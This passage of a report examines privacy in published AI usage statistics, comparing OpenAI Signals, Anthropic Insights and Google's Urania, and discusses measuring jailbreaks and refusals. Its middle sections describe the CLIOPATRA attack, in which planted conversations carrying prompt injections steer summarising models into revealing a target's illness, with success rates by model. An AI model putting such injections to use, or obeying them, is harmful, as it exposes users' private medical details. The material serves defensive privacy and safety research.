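Revising the figures for old months adds to the privacy loss for messages from those months. Version 1.0 covered July 2024 to December 2025 at ε = 2, and version 3.0 published new figures for the same months from a larger sample. If the budgets are separate, a message from July 2024 has ε = 2 from the first release and more than 1 from the third, for a total above 3. Version 2.0 may have added more. OpenAI could keep the total from growing by setting one budget for each month and dividing it among all the releases that will cover that month.

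A user who is active every month also loses some privacy with each new quarter, and a message-level budget does not limit that user's total privacy loss. A person who sends 300 messages a month sends 8,100 over the 27 months in version 3.0.

Signals also includes analyses outside the downloadable tables. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) counts ten reports published between May and September 2026. One of them, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), compares the activity of a 0.1% sample of users over time. It gives no ε, although its figures add to the same people's privacy loss.

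The current download page, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), no longer contains the February explanation. It refers readers instead to the data dictionary, which is now the main document outsiders have for checking all this. The page is better in one respect, because it no longer includes the sentence about single individuals. But readers need N, the sampling rate and the resulting standard deviation to verify the noise, and the version 1.0 README gives only the formulas.

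### What outsiders have done with the data

OpenAI's licence lets anyone reuse the data with attribution. The latest release sorts work requests from nearly 100 countries into 165 activities, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) invites researchers to combine it with other economic data.

Rijo went through all 24 spreadsheets in version 3.0. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), he found that the share of requests related to work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% between July 2024 and September 2026. The share for help with programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. He also used the data to assess ChatGPT as a place for advertising. OpenAI shows adverts only on its Free and Go plans, and about three quarters of requests on the Free plan were unrelated to work.

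These shifts are far too large for privacy noise or sampling error to explain, but they do not necessarily mean that people use AI less for work, because the data leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If programmers moved from ChatGPT to Codex, programming would shrink in the tables even if they used OpenAI's models more.

The figures also depend on how OpenAI samples. According to Rijo, the NBER paper found that non-work use rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% in June 2025. In version 3.0, the share is 48.4% in July 2024 and reaches only 67.8% by September 2026. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, also noticed that information seeking grew less than in earlier data. OpenAI had warned in February that its new sampling method would change some of the shares. Joining the two series would produce a break of several percentage points, over a thousand times the effect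 of the noise.

Readers can't easily judge how precise the figures for smaller groups are, because the version 1.0 files contain shares and rankings but no margins of error or sample sizes. OpenAI warns that figures for small groups vary more, but someone comparing two US states has to guess how many messages each share is based on. OpenAI could publish a noisy sample size for each group, though this would use some of the privacy budget.

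### Could Signals carry safety statistics?

Signals has no label for abuse, jailbreaks or refusals. The topic classifier sorts messages by the kind of help the user wants, so a request for malware would probably count as computer programming, and a jailbreak disguised as a story could count as fiction or role play. To count refusals, OpenAI would have to add a second classifier for the model's replies, because the current one labels only the user's message.

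New labels alone would not be enough to measure jailbreaks. In the invented service, 20,000 of 500 million conversations contain the common type of jailbreak, or 4 in every 100,000. A sample of the size used in version 1.0 would contain about four cases, and chance could easily make that zero or eight. The noise would add an error of similar size. The sample could contain even fewer cases, because Signals samples messages rather than conversations, and a jailbreak attempt may take up only one message in a long conversation.

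| Event in the invented service | Share of conversations | Expected cases in 100,000 | Expected cases in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 2% | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Common jailbreak | 0.004% | 4 | 40 |
| Rare jailbreak | 0.000008% | 0.008 | 0.08 |

With version 3.0's larger sample, the 40 expected cases would give an estimate of 20,000 ± 6,200 before any noise. That is precise enough to be roughly useful, but OpenAI's threshold of 100 would remove it. With the invented service's error rates, however, the classifier would report about 36 real jailbreaks and 100 false ones. The total of 136 would pass the threshold, so the table would show a figure made up mostly of false positives. The rare type would appear in the sample about once a year.

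Signals would work well for more common events. The sampling error for refusals would be about ±1.4% of the estimate. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. If a category made up the same percentage of messages, a sample of a million would contain about 1,500 cases, with a sampling error of ±5%.

The exclusions are a bigger obstacle, because they remove many of the people a safety statistic should cover. The February method left out minors, people who had opted out of having their data used for training, deleted conversations, and users whose accounts OpenAI had deactivated or banned. The passages Rijo quotes from the version 3.0 README still exclude minors, opt-outs and deleted accounts. They do not mention banned accounts, but that exclusion probably still applies. The version 1.0 README did not mention it either, although the methodology page at the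 time did, and OpenAI's June analysis also left out banned users.

Removing banned accounts makes sense in a study of ordinary use because it keeps spammers from distorting the results, but it would seriously bias a jailbreak count. If half of all attempts came from accounts that OpenAI later banned, the sample of a million would contain 20 cases instead of 40. A company that became better at catching offenders would report fewer attempts even if people tried just as often. Figures for past months could also change, because redrawing the sample for a new version would leave out accounts banned since the previous one.

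People can also remove themselves from the data by opting out of training, and a careful abuser has good reason to do so. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) explains that the remaining messages come only from the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Abuse through company accounts would therefore not appear.

OpenAI could therefore add refusal statistics to Signals with modest changes, but jailbreak statistics need a separate release. That release would have to count all conversations, including those from banned accounts, and cap each user's contribution, as the invented service's monthly release does.

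## Anthropic Insights and the attack on its privacy protections

OpenAI's Signals can count only the kinds of use on its list. Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, can find uses that nobody thought to look for, because it builds its list from the conversations themselves. Language models read a sample of chats with Claude, and the system groups similar chats and describes each group in a few sentences. Anthropic protects these descriptions with several informal safeguards rather than differential privacy. Researchers have shown on a copy of the system that planted conversations can get past these safeguards.

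### How the system works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the main steps:

1. **Extracting answers.** A model reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what task the user wanted help with. Anthropic calls each question a facet. The model has instructions to leave out names and other private details.
2. **Clustering.** A program converts the answers to an open question into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then sorts similar answers into groups, or clusters. Multiple-choice answers need no clustering, so the system just tallies them.
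3. **Minimum sizes.** The system drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Written summaries.** A second model reads a selection of answers from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to omit private information.
5. **Automated privacy check.** Another model rates each description from 1 (identifies someone) to 5 (completely general), and the system removes those with a low rating.

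Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 invented chats with known topics, and it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. To test privacy, they ran it on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. That is good evidence that the system protects privacy in ordinary conversations, but none of them was written to defeat it.

Anthropic also uses the system to find abuse, with the minimum sizes and the privacy check switched off. A small number of authorised staff can then trace results back to accounts. In one case the system found a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together the conversations revealed a spam network, which Anthropic banned.

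These internal runs also exposed errors in Anthropic's abuse classifiers. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in one cluster of unconstrained role play on sensitive themes. A developer that wants to publish abuse counts needs to find such errors first.

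### Why Anthropic did not use differential privacy

According to Tamkin and colleagues, differential privacy is difficult to apply because the system produces rich text descriptions. A program can hide one person's effect on a count by adding a random number, such as 1.3, but there is no equally simple way to hide it in a sentence. If one unusual conversation puts a rare disease into a description, the system might almost never have produced that description without it. Differential privacy doesn't allow one conversation to make that much difference. Clustering is also a problem because removing one conversation can move the boundaries between clusters and so change several descriptions at once.

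The argument is weaker for multiple-choice questions. Their categories are fixed in advance, so Anthropic could add noise to the tallies as in any other table, but it publishes them without noise.

### The pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR

Until 2026, outside researchers could read only the analyses that Anthropic chose to run. In August, Anthropic announced that three groups had designed their own studies: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR from about 250,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. All the conversations and sessions came from consumer accounts in April and May 2026.

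The researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them and returned cluster descriptions and tallies, so the researchers never saw a conversation. Because nobody could check the answers against the real chats, the groups first tried their questions on WildChat, whose conversations are public. This worked only partly, since WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude conversations do. Some questions that did well on WildChat produced misleading categories on the Claude data, and Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled the model.

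Under its agreements with the groups, Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. It asked the groups to correct some of their descriptions of the method. It had no say over their conclusions, and they could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company.

Anthropic staff read every cluster description before sharing it. They shared most descriptions of misuse but redacted those that explained how users got around Claude's safeguards. The table shows how much of the reviewed material they redacted or removed.

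| Study | Share of clusters | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures exclude the question that Anthropic withheld entirely. Staff also checked for privacy and quality problems, so the shares may include a few clusters unrelated to safeguards. Anthropic gave the researchers a brief reason for each change, but its Societal Impacts team, which ran the pilot, made the final decision on what to share.

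*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, by the Stanford team (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), describes the redactions differently from Anthropic. It says that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations because they violated its usage policies, and that all the paper's statistics cover the remaining ones. If so, the data would leave out misuse in general. By Anthropic's account, the data still includes most of the misuse and leaves out only the methods of evasion. Anyone using the data to study abuse needs to know which account is right.

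Redacting the methods is sensible, because readers can learn a working jailbreak from a good description of it. But Anthropic could replace the description with a plain label such as "attempts to bypass safeguards" and still publish the cluster's size. Without the size, outsiders learn what people tried to misuse Claude for but not how often they tried to defeat its protections.

### The Imperial College audit

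Before publishing the clusters, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, along with a document describing the attacks it wanted to rule out. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. Anthropic asked them to try to identify users or otherwise cause one of the harms on its list, such as linking a named person to a conversation, learning a sensitive fact about someone, or exposing a small group or a company's secret plans.

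They could not identify anyone and found no other violation, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy harm, since many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording.

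The result shows that skilled readers could not easily extract personal information from these particular clusters. Differential privacy provides a much broader guarantee, which holds however much time, money and outside knowledge an attacker has. The audit also began after Anthropic had collected the conversations, so the specialists could study the output but not try to influence it.

Anthropic's system hides small counts, but Anthropic acknowledges that readers can sometimes recover them by subtraction, a weakness that adding noise would address. If a cluster of 100 conversations shows 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium frustration, the one remaining conversation must have had high frustration. Anthropic does not treat this as a harm unless it leads to something worse, such as learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person.

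That is reasonable for a lone frustrated user among 100 strangers, but the same subtraction exposed Maria, and it becomes dangerous when a reader already knows who is in the cluster. Anthropic argues that readers cannot usefully combine studies this way because each study draws its own random sample. It says it would reconsider if several studies used the same sample.

### Summaries that quote people

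A description can leak private information even without an attack, for example by repeating a user's own words. Mehta (2026) measured this in *CanaryBench* with 3,000 invented conversations, about 60% of which contained planted strings such as made-up email addresses and phone numbers. A program clustered the conversations and summarised each cluster by quoting examples from it. Planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any (96.2%).

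Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and automatically redacted anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or planted string. No planted string appeared in the published clusters, but the number of clusters fell from 54 to 32.

The drop to zero overstates the protection, because the filter was designed to match the format of the planted strings. Mehta did not test the two defences separately, but the filter probably caused most of the drop, since a quotation exposes its author just as much in a cluster of 500 as in a cluster of 5. A filter of this kind would miss a phrase such as "the only dentist in the village". Anthropic Insights avoids the most obvious leaks by writing new descriptions instead of quoting, though the open-source project shows that distinctive wording can survive. *CanaryBench* did not test summaries written by a language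 model, or planted conversations designed to manipulate one.

### An attack with planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested this. The attacker is an outsider who knows a few facts about someone and wants to learn that person's illness. The attacker holds conversations with the chatbot that resemble what the target probably wrote, hoping the system will put them in the same cluster as the target's. These conversations also contain instructions aimed at the models that process them (prompt injection). If the attack works, the published description of the cluster reveals the target's illness.

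This attack defeats the protection that a minimum cluster size is meant to provide. A cluster of 50 conversations hides each user among 49 others only if each conversation comes from a different person. If the attacker wrote 49 of them, the only remaining conversation is the target's.

Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy they had built of Anthropic's system, not the live one. They ran the copy on 1,000 WildChat conversations plus one target conversation at a time. The 100 targets were invented, and their conversations mentioned an age, a gender, symptoms and a disease. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of 47 diseases to choose from. As a baseline, a language model given only this information guessed the right disease for 22% of targets.

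They ran the copy with four families of models: Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude. In the first two columns of results, the attacker had to name a disease for every target and guessed when the descriptions did not help. In the last two, the attacker answered only when a description matched the target.

| Models in the copy | Correct, with a simple text search | Correct, with a language model reading the descriptions | Targets for whom the attacker gave an answer | Share of those answers that were right |
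|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, but Anthropic uses Claude and wrote the system's instructions for Claude. With Claude, the attacker's 34% looks like a modest improvement on the baseline of 22%. The other two columns are more worrying, because for 17 of the 100 targets the attacker got the disease right and had good reason to be sure of it. A guess from the known facts is usually wrong and gives no such certainty.

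The first safeguard, instructing the models to remove personal information when extracting answers, failed before the attacker did anything. With Claude, 49% of the extracted answers still contained the disease and 53% the gender. The instructions list names, locations and phone numbers as examples of what to leave out, but not illnesses. Annamalai and colleagues argue that a system described as privacy-preserving should also protect medical details, and most users would surely agree.

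The automated privacy check did no better. Across the four model families, it flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the best possible rating. Using a stronger Claude model as the checker made no difference. The ratings make some sense for a description read alone, because an illness, an age and a gender could fit thousands of people, but the checker has no information showing that the cluster contains only one real person.

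In a second version of the attack, the descriptions looked harmless and rarely mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms. With Claude, this version worked almost as often as the open one. A human reviewer might well miss such a description, though Annamalai and colleagues did not test this with real reviewers.

The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. With Claude, an attacker who knew five symptoms could extract the disease of 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Since there were 100 targets, 2% is about two people, so the true rate at that size could be well below 1% or as high as 7%. The answers were still always right, but so few answers are weak evidence of the attack's accuracy.

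Some features of the experiment probably made the attack easier. Every target put all the relevant facts in one conversation, and the Claude version used Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, to extract the answers. A newer model might follow its privacy instructions more reliably and be harder to manipulate. But Annamalai and colleagues think better planted text could improve the attack, and an attacker could use newer models too.

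### Could someone do this to the real system?

Anthropic considered planted conversations in its August document and judged the effort "far out of proportion to the reward". It announces the sampling window only after a study has ended, so an outsider would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected at random from a very large amount of traffic, form a cluster above the minimum size, and pass both automated and human review.

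Annamalai and colleagues reply that privacy then depends on the attack being impractical rather than on a guarantee. They also point out that the pilot gave more people the knowledge an attacker needs. A researcher, or someone who knows one, could learn a study's questions and approximate dates in advance and plant conversations to match.

They say Anthropic did not consider this combination, which is largely right. Anthropic discusses outsiders who plant conversations and, separately, researchers who design malicious studies, but not someone who does both. It also describes planting only as a way to push a target into a small cluster. The attack worked because its text manipulated the models writing the descriptions, a method Anthropic does not discuss.

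Large-scale misuse of Claude makes it hard to argue that nobody could plant enough conversations for the attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which it accuses of using Claude's answers to train its own models. The traffic peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic banned at least one large group of these accounts, and it does not say whether any of the traffic came through the consumer plans that the pilot sampled.

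Random sampling is a much better defence, because the target's conversation has to be in the sample too. Suppose a study draws 250,000 conversations from a hypothetical total of 250 million. To get about 50 planted conversations into the sample, an attacker would need to plant 50,000, which the groups Anthropic describes could do in minutes at their peak rate. But a target with one relevant conversation has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, however many conversations the attacker plants. If the attack works for 2% of sampled targets, it succeeds about once in 50,000 attempts.

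Someone trying to learn a particular colleague's diagnosis would therefore be very unlikely to succeed. Success becomes more likely if the target discusses the illness in many conversations, if the attacker targets thousands of people at once, or if Anthropic runs many more studies, as it hopes to. Sampling gives no further protection to people who end up in a sample, as with any result published from a sample without added noise.

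When the researchers privately reported their findings, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from this kind of attack. It said it was exploring restrictions on access to the system and better filters for sensitive content in both the extracted answers and the descriptions. These measures should help, as should the higher minimum sizes it announced after the audit, but nobody can calculate how much protection they add, and an attacker can adapt to each of them. In tests by Annamalai and colleagues, Urania, the differentially private alternative from Google Research, resisted the attack better than the automated check did.

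### What the researchers gained

Most of the main results from Stanford did not need written descriptions. Shao and colleagues found that 56% of the conversations with an assessable task involved consequential or high-stakes work, that people led the work in 72% of conversations, and that 49.7% contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding. Each figure is the share of conversations with a certain label, so a developer could write the labels in advance and publish the shares with differential privacy.

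The noise would be small even for a study this detailed. The Stanford data cover 17 questions. If all 17 had fixed categories, one conversation could appear in 153 tables, one for each question and one for each of the 136 pairs of questions. Gaussian noise at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ would then have a 95% error of about ±100 conversations per cell, or 0.04% of the sample. This would protect single conversations, but protecting whole users would require more noise or a cap on conversations per user. The 56%, the 72% and the 49.7% would barely change, but a cross-tabulation within a cluster of 100 conversations would become useless.

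Noisy counts could not have revealed categories that nobody had written down. The Stanford data include 185 clusters of user requests, 61 of high-stakes tasks and 88 describing friction. A researcher could have thought of some beforehand, such as creating slide decks, but is very unlikely to have thought of them all. The clusters let the researchers see where people hand over the most control. Claude did the work with little or no human direction in 58.7% of conversations about creating slide decks and 53.3% of those about converting documents, compared with 18.2% overall.

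The clusters also help researchers find problems to investigate. According to Anthropic's summary of Oxford's early results, users tended to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed. Anyone designing a count of wrongful refusals could use descriptions of such conversations to decide which kinds of refusal to count separately.

The cluster sizes are poor statistics. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics but are assigned to only one cluster. The system also tends to exaggerate harm, because its instructions favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour and a model asked to find a fault in every conversation will report one even where there is none. For example, it can describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore strongly advises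 against using the descriptions to measure how common a harm is, and recommends fixed categories instead.

Even with fixed categories, accuracy depends on the questions used to assign them. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten WildChat conversations. At first the model agreed with the human labels 56% of the time, and the team rewrote the questions until it agreed every time. But they used the same ten conversations to improve the wording and to measure agreement, so the perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy on the other 249,834. An error of even one percentage point in the labels would be 25 times as large as the privacy noise.

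The pilot's method would find almost no rare abuse. In the invented service, the common jailbreak occurs in 4 of every 100,000 conversations, so a sample of 250,000 would contain about ten cases. With a minimum cluster size of 50, those cases would be dropped or merged into a broader group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the system isn't useful for detecting rare behaviour, even when a single case could have serious consequences.

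A developer could use both approaches in turn. Its staff could use clustering internally to discover a new kind of jailbreak, define it, and add it as a fixed row to the next month's noisy release. The public would learn how common it is without seeing any text generated from users' conversations, although adding the row would reveal that someone had tried the jailbreak.

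## Urania and the search for unknown kinds of use

A table with fixed rows can't show a jailbreak that nobody had thought of when the developer wrote the rows. Anthropic Insights can find one by clustering conversations, but it has no formal limit on how much a single conversation can reveal. Urania, the Google Research method, also clusters conversations and describes the clusters, but under differential privacy, which sets such a limit. It works best for common topics. Rare topics, which include most new kinds of abuse, tend to disappear at the strictest privacy settings.

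### From conversations to summaries

Liu and colleagues produce the summaries in five steps:

1. **Turning text into numbers.** A language model summarises each conversation in one sentence, and a program converts the sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
2. **Private clustering.** An algorithm looks for points around which many of these lists lie, and adds noise to hide the effect of any single conversation. It returns only these points, the cluster centres. Each conversation then joins the cluster with the nearest centre.
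3. **Noisy sizes.** The program adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those whose noisy size is below a threshold.
4. **Noisy keyword tally.** The program samples conversations from each remaining cluster. A language model picks up to five keywords for each one from a set list of about 200. The program counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps those with the highest totals.
5. **Summaries.** A language model writes a title and a short description of each cluster from these keywords alone.

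An empty cluster can pass the threshold by chance. It then receives random keywords, so a few of the topics that Urania reports may not exist.

Clustering, sizes and keyword tallies each use part of the privacy budget, and the parts add up:

ε = ε(clustering) + ε(sizes) + ε(keywords).

The keyword tallies use their part of the privacy budget only once, even with thousands of clusters, because each conversation belongs to just one cluster. Writing the summaries is post-processing, so it uses none of the budget. If the keyword list comes from the same conversations, creating that list uses a fourth part.

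The privacy guarantee holds even if someone manipulates the language models. The models that read conversations process each one separately, so whatever they return, one conversation affects only one point in the clustering, one cluster size and at most five keyword counts, as long as the program enforces that limit. The model that writes the summaries receives only noisy keywords, so an instruction planted in Maria's cluster can't make it repeat what she wrote.

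The guarantee limits leaks of sensitive data to what ε allows, which can be a lot. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, go further and wrongly write that it makes it impossible for the model to reveal sensitive data.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the summaries are accurate, since a model can misdescribe the keywords it receives. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) adds a program that checks each concept, number and ranking in a summary against the noisy data. The program can catch invented claims but not errors in that data.

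### Fewer topics, but summaries that judges preferred

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They compared its summaries with those from a simplified copy of Anthropic's system that has no formal privacy guarantee. Topic coverage is the share of topics in the copy's summaries that also appear in Urania's. The total ε in the table includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for making the keyword list.

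| Setting | ε for clustering | ε for keyword tallies | Total ε | Topic coverage | Private summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 0.723 | 62% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.461 | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.271 | 69% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.078 | 64% |

Without noise, coverage was 0.907. Even the "high privacy" setting is weak by the usual standards, because ε = 5 could leave Maria's manager almost certain.

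Most of the loss comes from the clustering. With more noise, the algorithm finds fewer usable centres and places many of them far from any conversation. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Between the two weakest settings it fell by only 11%, but coverage fell by 36%, so some kinds of conversation may disappear much earlier than others, though the evaluation couldn't show which.

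Noise also distorts the keyword counts. One conversation can add five keywords, so the noise on each count has a scale of 5/ε(keywords). At the strongest privacy setting, this scale is 5, and the largest of 200 such noise values is typically about 25. A keyword that nobody used can therefore outrank one that appears in 20 conversations.

The preferences in the last column come from a language model that saw randomly chosen conversations, each with its private and non-private summaries, and picked the better summary. With other keyword lists, the model preferred the private summaries up to 70% of the time. They can do this well despite the collapse in coverage because most randomly chosen conversations are about common topics, which a broad summary fits reasonably well. Losing a rare topic lowers coverage as much as losing a common one, but affects few of the judged conversations.

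The preference is also weak evidence of quality. When the model scored the summaries separately from 1 to 5, both the private and non-private ones averaged below 1.4. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The non-private summary was "Russian Language Support and Communication", and the private one was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suggest that the keyword list may have lacked the word "Russian", and that human judges might notice such losses more readily than the model.

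### Urania under attack

Liu and colleagues also tried to detect whether a medical conversation was in a small data set by looking for similar summaries. This attack scored 0.53 against Urania at ε = 21 and 0.58 against the non-private copy, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. With only 200 runs, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

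Annamalai and colleagues ran a harder test with the planted conversations they had used against their copy of Anthropic's system. The table gives the share of the attacker's answers that named the right disease, but not how often the attacker could answer.

| Models | Urania, ε = 25 | Urania, ε = 50 | Copy of Anthropic's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% |
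| Llama | 35% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |

In Urania, noise can push an unrelated disease to the top of the tally, and the attacker can't tell the difference.

These values of ε guarantee almost no privacy. At ε = 25, a result can be about 72 billion times as likely with the target's conversation as without it, and at ε = 50, about 5 × 10²¹ times. Annamalai and colleagues chose these values to compare Urania with Anthropic's automated check, not as sensible settings. The noise still protected many targets at ε = 25, but the formal bound doesn't guarantee that another attack would fail.

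The tested version was also easier to attack than the full system. It did not add noise to sizes or apply a size threshold, and its keyword list contained every disease the targets could have. With a general list of 200 keywords, most of these diseases could not have appeared in a summary.

A small ε would give real protection. Changing the disease in a conversation amounts to removing one conversation and adding another, which doubles ε. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts out 22% sure of a disease could become at most 68% sure, however many conversations they plant, apart from the small allowance δ.

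### What the threshold must hide

Urania can describe a new jailbreak only if suitable words are on its keyword list. A list made from older public chats will probably lack them. Drawing the list from the private conversations can help. At the "low privacy" setting, coverage was 0.514 with a list from public chats and 0.589 with keywords a language model proposed from the private conversations. But it was only 0.461 with keywords chosen from the private conversations by word frequency. A word that only one person used could also expose that person, so the program must choose the words privately too.

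*Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) traces the standard method to a 2009 study of search logs. This method counts how many people used each word, adds noise, and publishes only the words whose noisy count exceeds a threshold. *DP-SIPS* (2023) finds the same basic steps in several later algorithms, which differ mainly in how they weight each person's contributions.

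Suppose users invent a jailbreak that they call the "lighthouse prompt". The program counts accounts, each account can add only one name, and the developer chooses ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The formula that Liu and colleagues use gives the threshold

τ = (1/ε) × ln((e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / ((e^ε + 1) × δ)) ≈ 13.04, rounded up to 14.

The noise is a whole number between −14 and 14, with values near zero the most likely. The program publishes the name if the count plus the noise is above 14.

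| Accounts that used the jailbreak | Chance that its name appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 5 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 14 | 27% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 20 | 99.8% |
| 29 or more | 100% |

A better algorithm can't change this much. If only Maria used the prompt, its name could not appear without her data, so it may appear with probability at most δ. Each further account can multiply the probability by at most e^ε and add δ. For n accounts, the limit is therefore

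δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((n−1)ε)).

For five accounts, this is about 1 in 12,000, so any method that reliably revealed a jailbreak after five people had tried it would break the guarantee.

This is a serious problem for early warning, since a warning is most useful while few people know the jailbreak. In practice the threshold is often much higher than 14:

- **More names per account.** If each account can add five names, the threshold rises to 66. The invented service's rare jailbreak, with 40 accounts, would then appear only about once in 400 releases.
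- **Weekly releases.** If the developer publishes every week and wants ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for the whole year, each week's threshold is 683 accounts, even with one name per account.
- **Sampling.** With a 1% sample of accounts, amplification lowers the threshold to 2 accounts in the sample. But about 270 people would have to use the jailbreak before its name had an even chance of appearing, compared with 15 in the full data.

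The developer's own security staff don't need to wait for any threshold, because they can search the logs directly. The delay affects the public and outside researchers, who would learn of a new jailbreak only after it had spread.

### Systems that came after Urania

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) replaces the private clustering that made Urania lose so many topics. A language model writes keywords for each conversation, and the program publishes those common enough to pass a threshold. A model then proposes topics based on these keywords and assigns each conversation to one of the topics. The process repeats within each topic to find subtopics.

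With a small privacy budget, fewer keywords pass the threshold, so the topics become broader. If none pass, the model generates topics from its general knowledge. In tests on six public data sets, such as banking questions and film reviews, models could match texts to CALLIOPE's descriptions much more accurately than to Urania's. CALLIOPE used half of Urania's total ε but cost over four times as much on the largest data set ($175 against $40). The tests did not measure whether CALLIOPE can find new kinds of abuse.

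*SHIP* (Chen, Ni et al., 2026) also lets a model suggest categories that the data might have missed. A suggested category's name reveals nothing about users, so the category needs no privacy threshold and can appear with a noisy count even if few users fall under it. This helps with rare abuse of known kinds, but a new kind of jailbreak still has to pass the threshold unless the model guesses it.

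SHIP publishes an artificial table with similar statistics to the real one. At ε = 1, a model using this table answered 63% of factual questions about WildChat correctly, compared with 6% for a model using Urania's summaries. Urania was at a disadvantage because Chen and colleagues designed SHIP for such questions. SHIP did badly at recovering long sequences of topics, even at ε = 10, because each exact sequence is rare. For the same reason, the table could omit jailbreaks that unfold over many steps.

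### Protecting a user with many conversations

All three systems protect single conversations. Razeghi explains that Urania's guarantee has no fixed limit for a whole user because one person's conversations can jointly affect the clustering and then change the sizes and keywords of several clusters. For someone with ten conversations, Urania's "high privacy" setting guarantees only ε = 50, the same value at which the planted conversations often succeeded.

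A very small ε for each conversation partly solves this. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's use of Urania on a random sample of 2.1 million real Gemini conversations that involved making or editing images. It reports ε ≤ 0.04 and δ = 0 for each conversation, so a user with 25 conversations still has a guarantee of ε ≤ 1.

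Sampling probably accounts for much of this strong guarantee. Without sampling, a single count at ε = 0.04 would need noise with a scale of 25, and the study covers 831 clusters and 21 features. If Google sampled 1 in 1,000 conversations, the analysis of the sample could use ε ≈ 3.7. The study's privacy section doesn't give the sampling rate or the division of the privacy budget, so readers can't check how much noise Google added.

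The study was also only a partial search for unknown kinds of use. With δ = 0, Urania can't publish words that it found only in these conversations, so the keywords must have come from a list made without using the conversations. For recreational images, the researchers kept only clusters that matched trends they already knew from the press, social media and blogs. They couldn't check the labels against real conversations, and they describe the results as directional rather than precise.

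Razeghi's own system, DP-SPIN, protects whole users with a contribution cap. It scores each text on a fixed set of concepts, and the scores for one text add up to at most 1. It then totals each user's scores and scales them down if the total exceeds the cap. Razeghi tested this version on Amazon and Yelp reviews. But the concepts must be chosen before the system sees the data, so it can't discover new ones.

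User-level methods for discovering new words already exist. *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) defines the privacy unit as all of one user's data. A developer could combine such a method with CALLIOPE by capping how many keywords each account adds across all its conversations. The developer would also have to cap each account's contribution across topics, because one user's conversations can fall into several topics. Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with user-level protection to future work.

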